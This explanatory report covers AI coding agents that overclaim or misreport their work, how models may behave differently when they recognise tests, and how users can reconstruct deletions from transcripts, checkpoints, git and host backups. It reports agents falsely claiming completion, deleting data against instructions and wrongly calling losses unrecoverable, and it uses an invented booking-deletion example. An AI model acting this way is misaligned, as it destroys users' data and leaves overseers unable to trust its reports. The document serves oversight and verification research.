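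In OverclaimBench, more capable models weren't more honest about gaps in their reviews. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable general-access model in July 2026, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. But it misled users in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews (75.5 percent), compared with 59.0 percent for Opus 5. In their subagent experiment, Smyth and colleagues likewise found no effect of capability on misleading reports within the Claude or GPT family.

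After o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. That may explain why GPT-5 never concealed that a file didn't exist in Guo and colleagues' test. But the later GPT-5.6 models misled users in 93.6 percent of the OverclaimBench reviews they left incomplete. Training a model to admit that it can't do a task may not teach it to admit that it stopped early.

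Newer models aren't consistently more honest. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 describes the model as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. Following such instructions is different from claiming, unprompted, that work is complete. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide to a model released in November, still includes advice for when "a turn ends before the work is done".

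System cards can also be hard to compare. OpenAI changed some of its alignment tests after publishing the card for GPT-6 Astra and added new results in an appendix. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card's section on an internal hallucination test didn't even give the number of test items.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that recognising a test influenced a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour. If models make fewer false claims in a developer's tests, they could therefore have become more honest or better at recognising tests.

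### Damage, accusations and recovery

Guo and colleagues, Advani, and Smyth and colleagues all tested completion reports. Their agents didn't have to explain a deletion, answer an angry user or say whether lost data could be restored. Smyth and colleagues avoided questioning agents afterwards, partly to make them less likely to suspect a test. These tests therefore don't show how often agents are wrong when they confess or say whether data can be recovered.

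Two October 2026 benchmarks use situations closer to an incident. In one task from *DecepEval* (2026), the agent has to revoke a login credential that may have been stolen, check separately that the revocation worked, and write a record closing the incident. Each task has a neutral version and one with an added condition meant to induce deception, so researchers can isolate its effect. *AgentDecept* (2026) adds pressure to AppWorld tasks and compares the agent's report with the sequence of tool results. In both, the pressure is part of the task, whereas Lemkin and Crane confronted their agents after the damage.

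Researchers could adapt these methods to test confessions. They could set up a disposable project in which an ordinary clean-up command deletes real files because of something they planted, such as a folder that is really a link. They would also keep a backup that the agent could find. Afterwards they would ask some agents a neutral question about the missing files and accuse others of destroying them. A third group would face the same accusation in a project where nothing was missing. Because the researchers would know the action, the cause and whether a backup existed, they could measure errors about each separately. The third group would show how often agents confess to damage that never happened.

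## What transcripts, checkpoints and provider records can recover

Researchers who stage a deletion know what the agent will delete and where the spare copy is, but a user who loses real data has only the records that programs were already keeping when the command ran. Some of those records show which command ran and what it returned, and others contain a copy of the lost data. Few do both, so a user can know in detail how the data was lost and still be unable to recover it.

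### A deletion at 14:02

Suppose Ana, whose invoices disappeared in the earlier example, also runs a website that takes bookings. She asks an agent to tidy up the site's database.

| Time | Event | Bookings in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 13:30 | The hosting service saves a checkpoint | 960 |
| 13:30 to 14:02 | Customers make 40 bookings | 1,000 |
| 14:02 | The agent runs `DELETE FROM bookings;` and the database returns `DELETE 1000` | 0 |
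| 14:20 | Ana notices. Customers have made three more bookings | 3 |

If Ana has a complete transcript but no checkpoint, she knows the exact command, the minute it ran and the number of rows it removed, so she can stop the agent from doing it again. But she can't identify the affected customers or restore their bookings from the transcript, because the database returned only a row count.

If Ana has the checkpoint but no transcript, she can restore 960 bookings within minutes. However, the service saved the checkpoint half an hour before the deletion, so it doesn't show what happened. Ana doesn't know whether the agent, a colleague or a fault in the website emptied the table, and it may happen again that afternoon. She may not realise that 40 bookings are still missing, since a table with 960 rows looks normal.

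With both records, she can subtract 960 from 1,000 and look for 40 bookings made between 13:30 and 14:02, assuming nobody cancelled one in that time. Confirmation emails or payment records might contain them, as they did for PocketOS's customers. She also needs to copy the three newest bookings somewhere safe before rolling back, because the rollback replaces the current database.

Some database hosts keep a history of every change, including the data in each row. With that history, Ana could restore the table as it stood at 14:01, with all 1,000 bookings. She couldn't do this from the agent's transcript, because it contains only the instruction to delete the bookings.

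### What the transcripts keep

The main coding agents store their transcripts on the user's own machine. In these paths, `~` stands for the user's home folder.

| Product | Where the transcripts are | What an investigator could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `~/.claude/projects/`, one file per session | Subagents' steps and very large outputs, which are in separate files |
| Codex | `~/.codex/sessions/`, sorted by date | The whole session, if the user had switched recording off |
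| Gemini CLI | `~/.gemini/tmp/`, in a folder for each project | Sessions more than 30 days old |
| Antigravity CLI | `~/.gemini/antigravity-cli/brain/`, in a folder for each conversation | The rest of any shortened output, which is apparently in a second file |
| Cursor | Cursor's application data folders | Deletions by shell command, if the investigator checks only the table of deleted files |

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's transcript can contain messages, tool calls and the standing instructions the model received, including project instruction files. Those instructions could settle a dispute like the one over Lemkin's code freeze, where nobody outside Replit could check what the agent had received.

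Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, calls this a "nasty default" and notes that users can't turn deletion off entirely, though his suggested setting of 99,999 days delays it for about 274 years. Thirty days is enough when a database fails at once, but someone who needs last year's invoices only at tax time could easily find them missing after the transcript has been deleted.

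When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces the older messages in the context window with a summary, but the originals stay in the transcript. According to Anthropic, when a user resumes a session, Claude Code loads only the latest summary and whatever followed it. If the user then asks about a deletion, the agent may answer from the summary, even though the exact command is still in the transcript file on disk.

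Delegated work is easy to overlook because Claude Code writes each subagent's steps to a separate file, while the main transcript receives the subagent's final summary and some totals. Pearce's *Inside the subagent trace file* examines a sample run in which the main transcript shows seven tool calls in about 132 seconds. Four were file reads, but only the subagent's file shows which files it read. If a subagent had deleted a folder, the main transcript might show that it ran three shell commands and finished successfully, but not what the commands were.

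Anthropic states that subagents in Claude Code can now start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation, so the relevant command may be several files away from the main transcript. Smyth and colleagues had a related problem with OverclaimBench because each product stored subagent activity differently. They had to collect those records separately before they could tell what an agent had read.

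Pearce also found that Claude Code moves very large outputs to a folder called `tool-results` and leaves a shortened preview in the transcript. The evidence that identified the June 2026 deletion in Cursor was 95 kilobytes of error messages. Claude Code might move an output of that size to `tool-results`, and somebody reading only the transcript would then see only the preview.

Codex writes one timestamped file per session. The file includes the user's approval decisions along with the prompts, responses and tool calls (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Session Transcripts*). Users sometimes misremember what they approved, and the Antigravity user who lost much of a C: drive gave two different descriptions of the permissions. An approval record can settle what the user approved. But Codex doesn't write a transcript when run with the `--ephemeral` option (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Rollout Files*).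 Users have been able to archive sessions since June 2026, so a session that seems to be missing may be in the archive (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle*).

Gemini CLI saves prompts, responses, and the inputs and outputs of every tool. Gupta lost his files before Google turned this on by default in version 0.20.0, a change it announced in *Pick up exactly where you left off with Session Management*. Sessions are kept for 30 days by default, according to Google's *Session management*. When Gemini CLI deletes an old session, it also deletes its tool outputs and activity logs, so none of these records remain to reconstruct the session from.

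Google has since moved individual users from Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI. Gemini CLI was due to stop serving them on 18 June 2026, according to OSTechNix's *Google Is Replacing Gemini CLI with Google Antigravity*. In *Antigravity CLI Tutorial Series*, Irani found two transcripts for each conversation in the new tool's folders, `transcript.jsonl` and `transcript_full.jsonl`. Irani assumed from their names and contents that the first shortens large outputs and the second keeps them whole, in which case an investigator needs the second.

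The desktop version of Antigravity is harder to investigate. It saves conversations in a binary format, and a user who tried to open one thought it was encrypted, according to the forum thread *How can we read conversations that we’ve had with our Antigravity assistants*. Another forum post, *Bug Report*, describes how a whole conversation vanished from the sidebar when a user clicked undo on one message. Its file, about 920 kilobytes, was still on the disk. A transcript that the product no longer displays may still exist, though its owner may need Google's help to read it.

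The June 2026 deletion is also the best evidence that Cursor stores commands, their output and the agent's reasoning. The user copied these records the same night, so the case doesn't show how long Cursor would have kept them. Reinstalling Windows without making the copy would probably have destroyed them.

### How Gemini CLI saves and restores files

Gemini CLI's checkpoints use git in a way that leaves the project's own git history alone. Google's *Checkpointing* describes the process:

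1. The agent asks to use a tool that modifies files, and the user approves.
2. Before running the tool, Gemini CLI saves the project's files in a shadow repository, a separate git history in the user's home folder.
3. It also saves the conversation so far and the tool call it is about to run.
4. The tool runs and changes the files.
5. If the user later types `/restore` and chooses this checkpoint, Gemini CLI returns every file in the project to its saved state and restores the conversation.
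6. It then proposes the original tool call again.

The last step deserves some care, because the proposed call may be the one that did the damage.

This feature is off by default, and users have to enable it in a settings file. Only a particular kind of tool call triggers a checkpoint, and Google gives the file-editing tools `write_file` and `replace` as examples. Each checkpoint's name normally includes the file that the tool was about to modify, which wouldn't make sense for most shell commands. A deletion by shell command therefore probably doesn't trigger a checkpoint.

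An earlier checkpoint can still help, because each one covers the whole project. Suppose Ana keeps invoices in `exports`, and her agent edits a build script and then runs `rm -rf exports`. The checkpoint from before the edit should contain the invoices. But if git is set to ignore `exports`, as it often is for folders of generated files, the checkpoint would probably leave them out.

Gupta might not have had a checkpoint even with the feature turned on. As far as the published session shows, his agent changed the files only through shell commands, so it may never have triggered one.

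Gemini CLI also has a `/rewind` command, which covers less than `/restore`. According to Google's *Rewind*, it reverses only changes made by the agent's editing tools, not those made by shell commands. A user who can't recover files with `/rewind` may still be able to recover them with `/restore`.

### How Claude Code saves and restores files

Claude Code's checkpoints are on by default. Anthropic describes them as follows:

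1. Claude Code creates a checkpoint each time the user sends a prompt.
2. As the agent works, Claude Code tracks the changes it makes with its file-editing tools and keeps snapshots of the affected files.
3. To go back, the user types `/rewind` or presses Escape twice, then picks an earlier prompt.
4. The user chooses whether to restore the files, the conversation or both.
5. Claude Code puts back the tracked files as they were before that prompt.

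It keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

The snapshots cover only files that the agent edited with its own tools. If the agent ran `rm -rf exports`, Claude Code would have no copies of invoices that the agent had never edited. The checkpoints also do not record overwrites made through the shell. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* gives the example of `echo > file.txt`, which replaces the contents of a file. Nor would they have recorded the deletions by the script that removed 48,000 files in September 2026.

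Rewinding in Claude Code usually doesn't restore files that a subagent edited. It also skips symbolic links and hard links, which are additional names for the same stored file, and shows a warning with the number of files skipped. If Claude Code tracked no file changes after the chosen prompt, the menu doesn't offer to restore files, so the option can be missing even when a shell command has deleted some.

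Antigravity CLI seems to have a similar limit. Irani had the agent build a small web app and then rewound to a point before it wrote any files. Four files disappeared, including `server.js` and `package.json`, but the `node_modules` folder and `package-lock.json` stayed. Running a package installer from the shell normally creates those two, so the rewind probably reversed the agent's edits but not the results of its shell commands. Irani didn't draw this conclusion, and one test isn't much evidence, but it fits Google's description of `/rewind` in Gemini CLI.

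Some other products do cover changes made by shell commands. Cline's *Checkpoints* says that the coding agent saves the project's files every time it modifies a file or runs a command. GitHub's Copilot CLI takes a snapshot when the user enters a prompt, and rewinding restores the entire workspace, including files that shell commands changed.

| Feature | On by default? | What triggers a save | After a shell command deletes a file |
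|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `/rewind` | Yes | Each prompt | Normally can't restore it |
| Gemini CLI, `/restore` | No | A request to edit a file | Can restore it if an earlier checkpoint contains it |
| Copilot CLI, `/undo` | Yes | Each prompt | Can restore it |
| Cline | Yes | Each file change or command | Can restore it |

Wider coverage makes rewinding riskier. GitHub warns that rewinding in Copilot CLI also reverses edits the user made by hand and deletes any file created since the snapshot. Rewinding also permanently removes the later session history, so a user who rewinds immediately after a deletion may get the files back but lose the record of how they disappeared. Copying the transcript first preserves that record.

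Checkpointing can also fail without anyone noticing. Tabnine's command-line agent uses git for its snapshots, as Gemini CLI does, and Tabnine states that checkpointing "will silently fail" if git isn't installed. Listing the checkpoints before starting risky work would reveal the failure.

### What git can return

Many developers rely on the project's git history instead, and Codex users have had little choice. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* that, as of April 2026, Codex had no finished undo feature and OpenAI had withdrawn an experimental `/undo` command that caused more problems than it solved. Vaughan calls git "your undo button" for Codex, provided that the user deliberately saves work to it.

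Git stores a version of a file when the user or the agent stages it (marks it for inclusion in the next commit) or commits it. It stores nothing about files that nobody has ever staged.

| What the agent destroyed | What git can return |
|---|---|
| A committed file | The last committed version |
| Recent edits that nobody had staged or committed | Nothing newer than the last saved version |
| Edits that somebody had staged but not committed | Often the contents, sometimes without the file's name |
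| A commit, by resetting the branch to an older one | Usually the whole commit, for several weeks |
| A file that nobody had ever added to git | Nothing |
| The project's `.git` folder | Only what exists in another copy of the repository |

When an agent resets a branch to an earlier commit with `git reset --hard`, the newer commits disappear from the branch, but git keeps them for a while. Git lists the branch's earlier positions in the reflog, where the user can find the old commit and return to it. The command also discards uncommitted edits to tracked files, which the reflog can't restore.

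Files that were never added to git are the most dangerous case because they often include things the user can't regenerate, such as passwords, local databases and uploaded documents, which developers keep out of git on purpose. Agents may run `git clean -fdx` to tidy a project, which deletes these files. A user can protect them beforehand by running `git stash --all` and then `git stash apply`, which leaves a temporary copy in git's storage, but that copy is inside the `.git` folder and is lost if the folder is deleted.

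A copy on a remote server such as GitHub protects against the loss of the whole folder, but it contains only what somebody pushed there. An agent with permission to force-push can overwrite the history on the server, though another developer's copy may still have the old commits.

### Replit's two databases

None of the checkpoints described so far covers a remote database. Replit's do, which is how Lemkin got his data back.

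His experience is a less reliable guide now because Replit has separated development from production, and a project rollback restores only the development database. The agent can't modify the production database directly, but the user can, and once the user publishes the app, code the agent wrote can too.

A customer who loses production data needs to restore the production database. Replit offers point-in-time restores separately from its checkpoints, and the customer chooses a date and time within the retention period. The separation makes sense because a developer who undoes a day's code changes would not want to erase a day's orders. But a customer who has read that "the rollback did work" for Lemkin could roll back the project, find the production database still empty, and wrongly conclude that the data is gone.

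### What hosting companies keep

An ordinary database backup is a copy made at one moment, usually on a schedule. If Ana's host made one every night at 02:00, restoring the latest one after the deletion at 14:02 would leave out about twelve hours of bookings.

Point-in-time recovery removes most of that gap. The host keeps a full copy and the database's log of every later change. To return Ana's bookings to 14:01, it loads the copy from 02:00, repeats the logged changes in order and stops just before the `DELETE`. Neon, which supplied Replit's databases in 2025, gets a similar result by keeping old versions of the data. Many hosts restore into a new database, so Ana could copy the 1,000 bookings back into the live one without disturbing the three that came in afterwards.

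To use point-in-time recovery well, Ana has to know when the deletion happened. If she restores to 14:05, she gets an empty table, and if she restores to 13:00 to be safe, she loses an hour of bookings. The transcript can't restore any data, but she can use its timestamp to choose a point just before the deletion. She has to work this out before the retention period ends.

With delayed deletion, the host hides a deleted item but keeps its contents intact for a waiting period, such as Railway's 48 hours for volumes. During that time, the customer can recover everything up to the moment of deletion. But this protects only the item that the request deleted. If an agent connects to the database and empties a table, delayed deletion can't restore the data, because the volume itself was not deleted.

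Some copies are available only through the provider's support staff, like the disaster backups that saved PocketOS. An empty backup list on a dashboard therefore means only that the customer can't restore anything without help. The customer needs to contact the provider quickly, because staff may not know how long such a copy will last until they check.

PocketOS needed those hidden copies because one request could delete both the volume and the ordinary backups inside it. Users can check in advance whether any single command or stolen password could destroy their data and its backup together. A replica, which is a live copy that follows the main database, usually doesn't protect against this because it repeats the deletion within seconds. A backup in another account that the agent's credentials can't reach would survive.

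Hosting companies also log the requests they receive. One such log, from Railway, confirmed the PocketOS agent's account. These logs typically identify the credential behind a request, but not the person or program that used it. If Ana and her agent share a token, the host's log alone may not show which of them deleted the database.

### The records compared

In this matrix, "before" means before the destructive action. A restore returns data only as it was when the record was made. The last column assumes the agent can run any command its user could.

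| Record | What was requested? | What was returned? | What changed? | What was there before? | Can it restore the data? | Could the agent alter or delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | Yes | Usually, though sometimes in a separate file | Only what the tools reported | Only what the agent had looked at | Only text that it happens to contain | Yes, if it is on the same machine |
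| Files or database as they are now | No | No | Only the end result | No | No, though deleted files may be recoverable from the disk | Yes |
| Claude Code checkpoint | No, but the transcript does | No, but the transcript does | Edits by the agent's file tools | Only for those edited files | Yes, for those files | Yes |
| Gemini CLI checkpoint | The tool call it was saved for | Only earlier results | By comparison with the current files | Yes, for files in the project | Yes, for those files | Yes |
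| Git history | No | No | Differences between commits | Committed versions | Yes, for committed files | Yes, and the remote copy too if it can force-push |
| Host's request log | Yes, for requests that reached the host | Often | Sometimes | No | No | Usually not |
| Scheduled backup | No | No | By comparison with the current data | Yes, as of the last backup | Yes, but not later changes | Yes, if its credentials allow it |
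| Point-in-time history | Not the agent's request | No | Yes, change by change | Yes, within the retention period | Yes, to a chosen moment | Usually only by deleting the database or its history |

The last column matters even if the agent has no reason to hide anything. The transcript, Claude Code's snapshots and Gemini CLI's shadow repository are all stored in the home folder, so an agent that wipes that folder can destroy them in one command. Anthropic's *Persist sessions to external storage* describes how developers who build on its software kit can send a copy of each transcript elsewhere as the agent works. Anthropic presents this mainly as a way to resume a session on another machine, but the record of a deletion can also survive this way, provided that the agent can't write to where the copy is stored.

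## Reconstructing an incident from claims and records

After a loss, some records expire, new data can overwrite others, and a hasty repair can destroy the rest, so what the user does first matters. The cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest an order for the work, and an invented incident can show the reason for each step.

### An empty table at 14:50

On a Thursday, Ana asks an agent to find out why a test of her website's booking form is failing. She tells it to ask before changing the database. At 14:50 she notices that the site shows no bookings and asks the agent whether it deleted them.

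The agent says yes, it ran a database migration at 14:46, although she had told it to ask first, and the migration deleted every booking. It says that it panicked when a test failed, that customer accounts are intact, and that no customers were notified. It also says the bookings can't be recovered because her host keeps no backups, but it offers to rebuild the table from a spreadsheet she exported on Monday.

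### Before judging the account

Ana should stop the agent before asking it anything else. If it imports Monday's spreadsheet into the live database, it will mix old rows with whatever is still there and make the damage harder to trace. She should interrupt the agent rather than use an undo or rewind command, because some products delete the session history after the point they rewind to.

Other programs may also be writing to the database, so she pauses the website and its scheduled jobs and changes the password the agent was using. She loses some bookings while the site is paused. A busier business might keep taking bookings and store them elsewhere. If an agent has deleted files from a computer's local disk, the user should stop using that disk before new files overwrite the deleted ones, and turn the computer off if the disk is the system drive.

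Next, Ana copies the transcript to another disk, including the separate files for subagents and large outputs. She also copies the current database, which may contain changes newer than any backup, and the project folder and its settings, which she will need later to test explanations. A copy like this let the Cursor user identify the command that had damaged a C: drive.

Then, before studying the transcript, she checks what her host can restore and contacts its support staff, because a backup may be gone by next week, while her copy of the transcript will still exist. Lemkin and Crane both got their data back after agents had called the loss irreversible, and in Crane's case the host's documentation and dashboard were misleading too. Ana's host keeps a history of every change for seven days and can restore the data as it was at any moment in that period into a new database. She has until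 the following Thursday to choose which moment to restore.

### One claim at a time

The agent's account is partly right, so Ana checks it claim by claim, starting with the claims that affect what she will restore. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar way of reviewing agents' work, which is to start with the claims that would matter most if they were false and ask what could disprove each one.

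Claims of success usually need checking before admissions of failure do. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. But those agents weren't answering an accusation, so the result gives little reason to trust a confession like the one Ana received.

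*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) distinguishes claims that can be settled by reading the recorded tool calls from claims that require checking the finished state. For example, the transcript can show that the agent ran a migration, but Ana has to look in the database to learn whether the customer accounts are intact.

*VeriCUA* (2026), a system for checking agents that operate computers, also distinguishes evidence by who produced it. It treats an agent's completion message as "asserted" evidence, which can suggest where to look but can't establish the outcome alone. A file read or database query can provide "attested" evidence, which is enough to establish the outcome. Ana can treat the confession as asserted evidence.

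| The agent's claim | Where Ana looks | What she finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ran a migration at 14:46 | Transcript | The migration command, at 14:46 | Supported |
| Ana had told it to ask first | Transcript | Her instruction, in her first message | Supported |
| The migration deleted every booking | Transcript | A query at 14:44 had already found no bookings, and the migration reported that it had nothing to change | Contradicted |
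| It panicked when a test failed | Transcript | A test did fail at 14:31, but nothing could show panic | Undetermined |
| Customer accounts are intact | Current database and the host's history | The same 640 accounts as at 14:30, with the same contents | Supported |
| No customers were notified | Transcript and the email company's log | The agent sent no email, but the website can send its own, and the email company hasn't replied | Undetermined |
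| The host keeps no backups | The host's restore page | Seven days of history | Contradicted |

Ana will probably never settle the claim about panic, but the email company can settle the one about notifications. Marking both as undetermined stops her from treating a lack of evidence as confirmation. *VeriCUA* likewise leaves a requirement "unknown" when the evidence doesn't settle it.

The table can't show what the agent left out, so Ana also has to go through the records for actions missing from the agent's account. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing an agent's log with an independent record in both directions. In its example, the agent's log lists three emails, but the email gateway recorded four. An auditor who only looked up the three logged emails at the gateway would find nothing wrong.

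The host's change history shows that a single statement removed every booking at 14:31. After checking that both records use the same time zone, Ana finds one command in the transcript at that time, `npm test`, which runs the website's tests. The agent had mentioned the failing test but had not said that the test run might have emptied the table.

### Testing the explanations on a copy

The timing suggests that the tests deleted the data, and Ana can check this without risking the live database. Her host restores the 14:30 version, which holds 1,212 bookings, into a new database. She makes a working copy of the project, points its settings at the restored database and removes the live password. If she left the password in, her experiment could delete the live data again.

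She runs the migration, and all 1,212 bookings are still there. She then runs the tests, and the bookings table is empty. The tests clear it each time they start, and the original settings had pointed them at the live database.

The experiment shows that the tests can delete the bookings, and the host's history shows that they were deleted when the agent ran the tests. Together, these are stronger evidence than either alone. The experiment depends on Ana having saved the project and settings as they were that afternoon. Yang and colleagues note that they couldn't restore the original working environments from the transcripts they studied.

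### What the wrong claim would have cost

Suppose Ana had discovered the host's history but believed the agent about the migration. She would have restored the database to 14:45, a minute before the migration ran. By then the table had been empty for 14 minutes, so the restored copy would have contained no bookings. She might have concluded that the agent was right about recovery and imported Monday's spreadsheet, losing three days of bookings.

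She knows the deletion happened at 14:31, so she can restore to the moment before it and copy the bookings back into the live database. She also knows to change the test settings. If she had blamed the migration, the next test run would have emptied the table again.

### Automating the comparison

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to compare a coding agent's completion report with the conversation and tool results that came before it. It picks out the claims it can check and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the four categories of false claim that the researchers had found in real sessions.

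For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The model could read and search the records but received no categories or further guidance.

They scored both methods with these measures:

precision = unfaithful claims correctly flagged ÷ all claims flagged

recall = unfaithful claims correctly flagged ÷ all unfaithful claims

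F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. It gives the two groups equal weight, although faithful claims were almost four times as common.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| F1 on unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
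| F1 on faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports, and the percentages imply that 484 were unfaithful. FaithDetector found 421 of these, missed 63 and wrongly flagged 42 faithful claims. The model given only a plain request found 289, missed 195 and wrongly flagged 78. A user who just asks a strong model to check a report should therefore expect it to miss many of the unfaithful claims, about two in five in this test.

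FaithDetector raises some false alarms because it requires too much confirmation. In one case, an agent reported that installing packages had created a file called `package-lock.json`. The file had been absent before, and the installation, which normally creates it, succeeded. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

These scores may not apply to an incident like Ana's. Yang and colleagues tested completion reports, not confessions, and left out claims they couldn't settle. FaithDetector can also use only the session's records. It might have detected the false claim about the migration, because the transcript contained the earlier query that found no bookings, but it would have had no evidence against the claim about backups, because the agent never opened the host's restore page.

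### Linking claims to evidence

Other tools are designed to show readers the evidence for each claim. LEDGER, the tracing system by Kim and colleagues, turns a session into a graph. Ordinary code first converts the transcript into a list of records. A model then groups related records and adds labelled links, for example from a changed file to the test that checked it, or from a result to the claim it supports. A reviewer can start at a claim and follow the links back to the original command and output.

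In one demonstration, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The function finds a path that visits given points in order. In its final status, the agent mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed two and let a reviewer see how much each had covered. The first tested the basic function, and the second tested a later fix for missing points.

The links are a model's interpretation and may be wrong, so Kim and colleagues describe the graph as an aid to auditing, not a source of truth. They demonstrated it on two sessions and didn't test whether it helped people find errors. LEDGER identifies files from the text of commands and their outputs, so if a script deletes thousands of files without printing their names, the graph will probably omit those files.

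Al Hasan and Biswas propose requiring an agent's status reports to include records of its commands, diffs of the files it changed and checks of the system's state. This evidence would have exposed the agent that falsely said it had reverted a configuration file. After a deletion, though, the state check has to cover what should have survived, which the Cursor agent's check did not do after it damaged a C: drive.

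Agents would have to check their work much more often to meet such a requirement. *Soei* (2026), which describes a system for keeping agents' claims separate from proof, examined 322 to-do items that agents had marked as completed after editing files. In 191 cases (59.3 percent), its classifier found no check between the edit and the item being marked as completed. The true share may be lower, because an audit confirmed only 22 of 30 cases that the classifier had labelled unverified.

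If an agent hasn't made a relevant check, it can at least say so. Yang and colleagues describe a session in which an agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. They suggest that the agent should have reported that the test with the stand-in passed and that startup in the real program still needed to be checked.

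### Whether people can check a long log

Logs of long sessions are tedious to read, which limits their use as records. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its steps as it works. In the first study, many participants found the log wordy and repetitive and missed small errors that mattered. One participant read that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the browser showed two.

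The researchers then designed an interface to make checking easier. It listed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked them to the relevant log entries and screenshots. In the third study, participants used both this interface and the original display to judge whether the agent's answers were correct, and half of them were not. The counts in the table are derived from the published averages.

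| Result | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.92%) | 37 of 48 (77.08%) |
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time per judgment | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |

Participants caught no more errors with the new interface than with the original. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that they had rejected with the original. They found errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but were more confident when they were wrong. With only 12 participants, these differences are uncertain.

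The interface may have raised confidence by repeating the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote its annotations by hand from the agent's log. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green check mark beside that requirement. Linking a claim to the agent's own statement makes the claim look better supported without adding any evidence.

A narrower selection of evidence can still save time. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 1,177 steps by web agents and judged that a person needed only 297 (25 percent) to check the answers. Their tool, which tries to pick out the relevant pages automatically, found 86.3 percent of them, and 80.2 percent of the pages it picked were relevant. In a study with 14 participants, those who completed the tasks correctly did so faster and with less effort when they used the tool. But it missed about one relevant page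 in seven, so users shouldn't rely on its selection alone.

The objection that logs are too long is strongest for routine work, where the user doesn't know whether anything went wrong. After a deletion, the user knows what is missing and roughly when it disappeared. Ana needed only a few entries from about 15 minutes of logs. Searching by time is often safer than searching by name, because the name of what was destroyed may not appear in the command that destroyed it, just as "bookings" doesn't appear in `npm test`.

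### Using a model to read the log

A model can search a long log much faster than a person can, and GLM-5.2 helped the Cursor user this way. Models are less reliable at judging what the log proves. The model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested accepted almost twice as many claims as they did.

Models also often overlook important actions when nobody tells them what to look for. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, gave eight models records of real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The models had to identify the decision the user should have checked and point to the evidence. Organising the records into a graph usually helped, but no model scored above 0.61 (presumably out of 1) on any of the three measures. In one of the study's illustrations, an agent's cleanup risks deleting saved data the user wanted to keep.

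Ana will therefore get more useful help if she asks a specific question, such as which commands between 14:00 and 14:50 could have changed the bookings table. The original agent may find the answer quickly, but it may also repeat its confession. A second model in a new session avoids this problem if Ana gives it the records without the confession. Gupta's second opinions went wrong partly because they started from his agent's confession. Whichever model she uses should have access only to copies.

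She should ask for the file, line and exact text behind each answer. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that automates this. Every claim must include the location of its source. A program checks exact values, such as amounts of money, against the stored values. A separate model judges claims that need interpretation. It sees only the claim and the cited passage, so a persuasive account of the rest of the session can't influence it. The system rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve.

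Ana can do much the same by hand. She searches her copy of the transcript for the quoted text and checks that it comes from a tool call or a returned result, not from one of the agent's messages. She then reads the entries on either side, because an accurate quotation can still support the wrong conclusion. A model could correctly quote the 14:46 migration command and blame it for the deletion, but the query two minutes earlier shows the bookings were already gone.

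The model can't quote a line to support a claim that no other command touched the table. Ana can check the claim by looking for deletions in the host's change history, then searching the main transcript and the subagents' files around those times.
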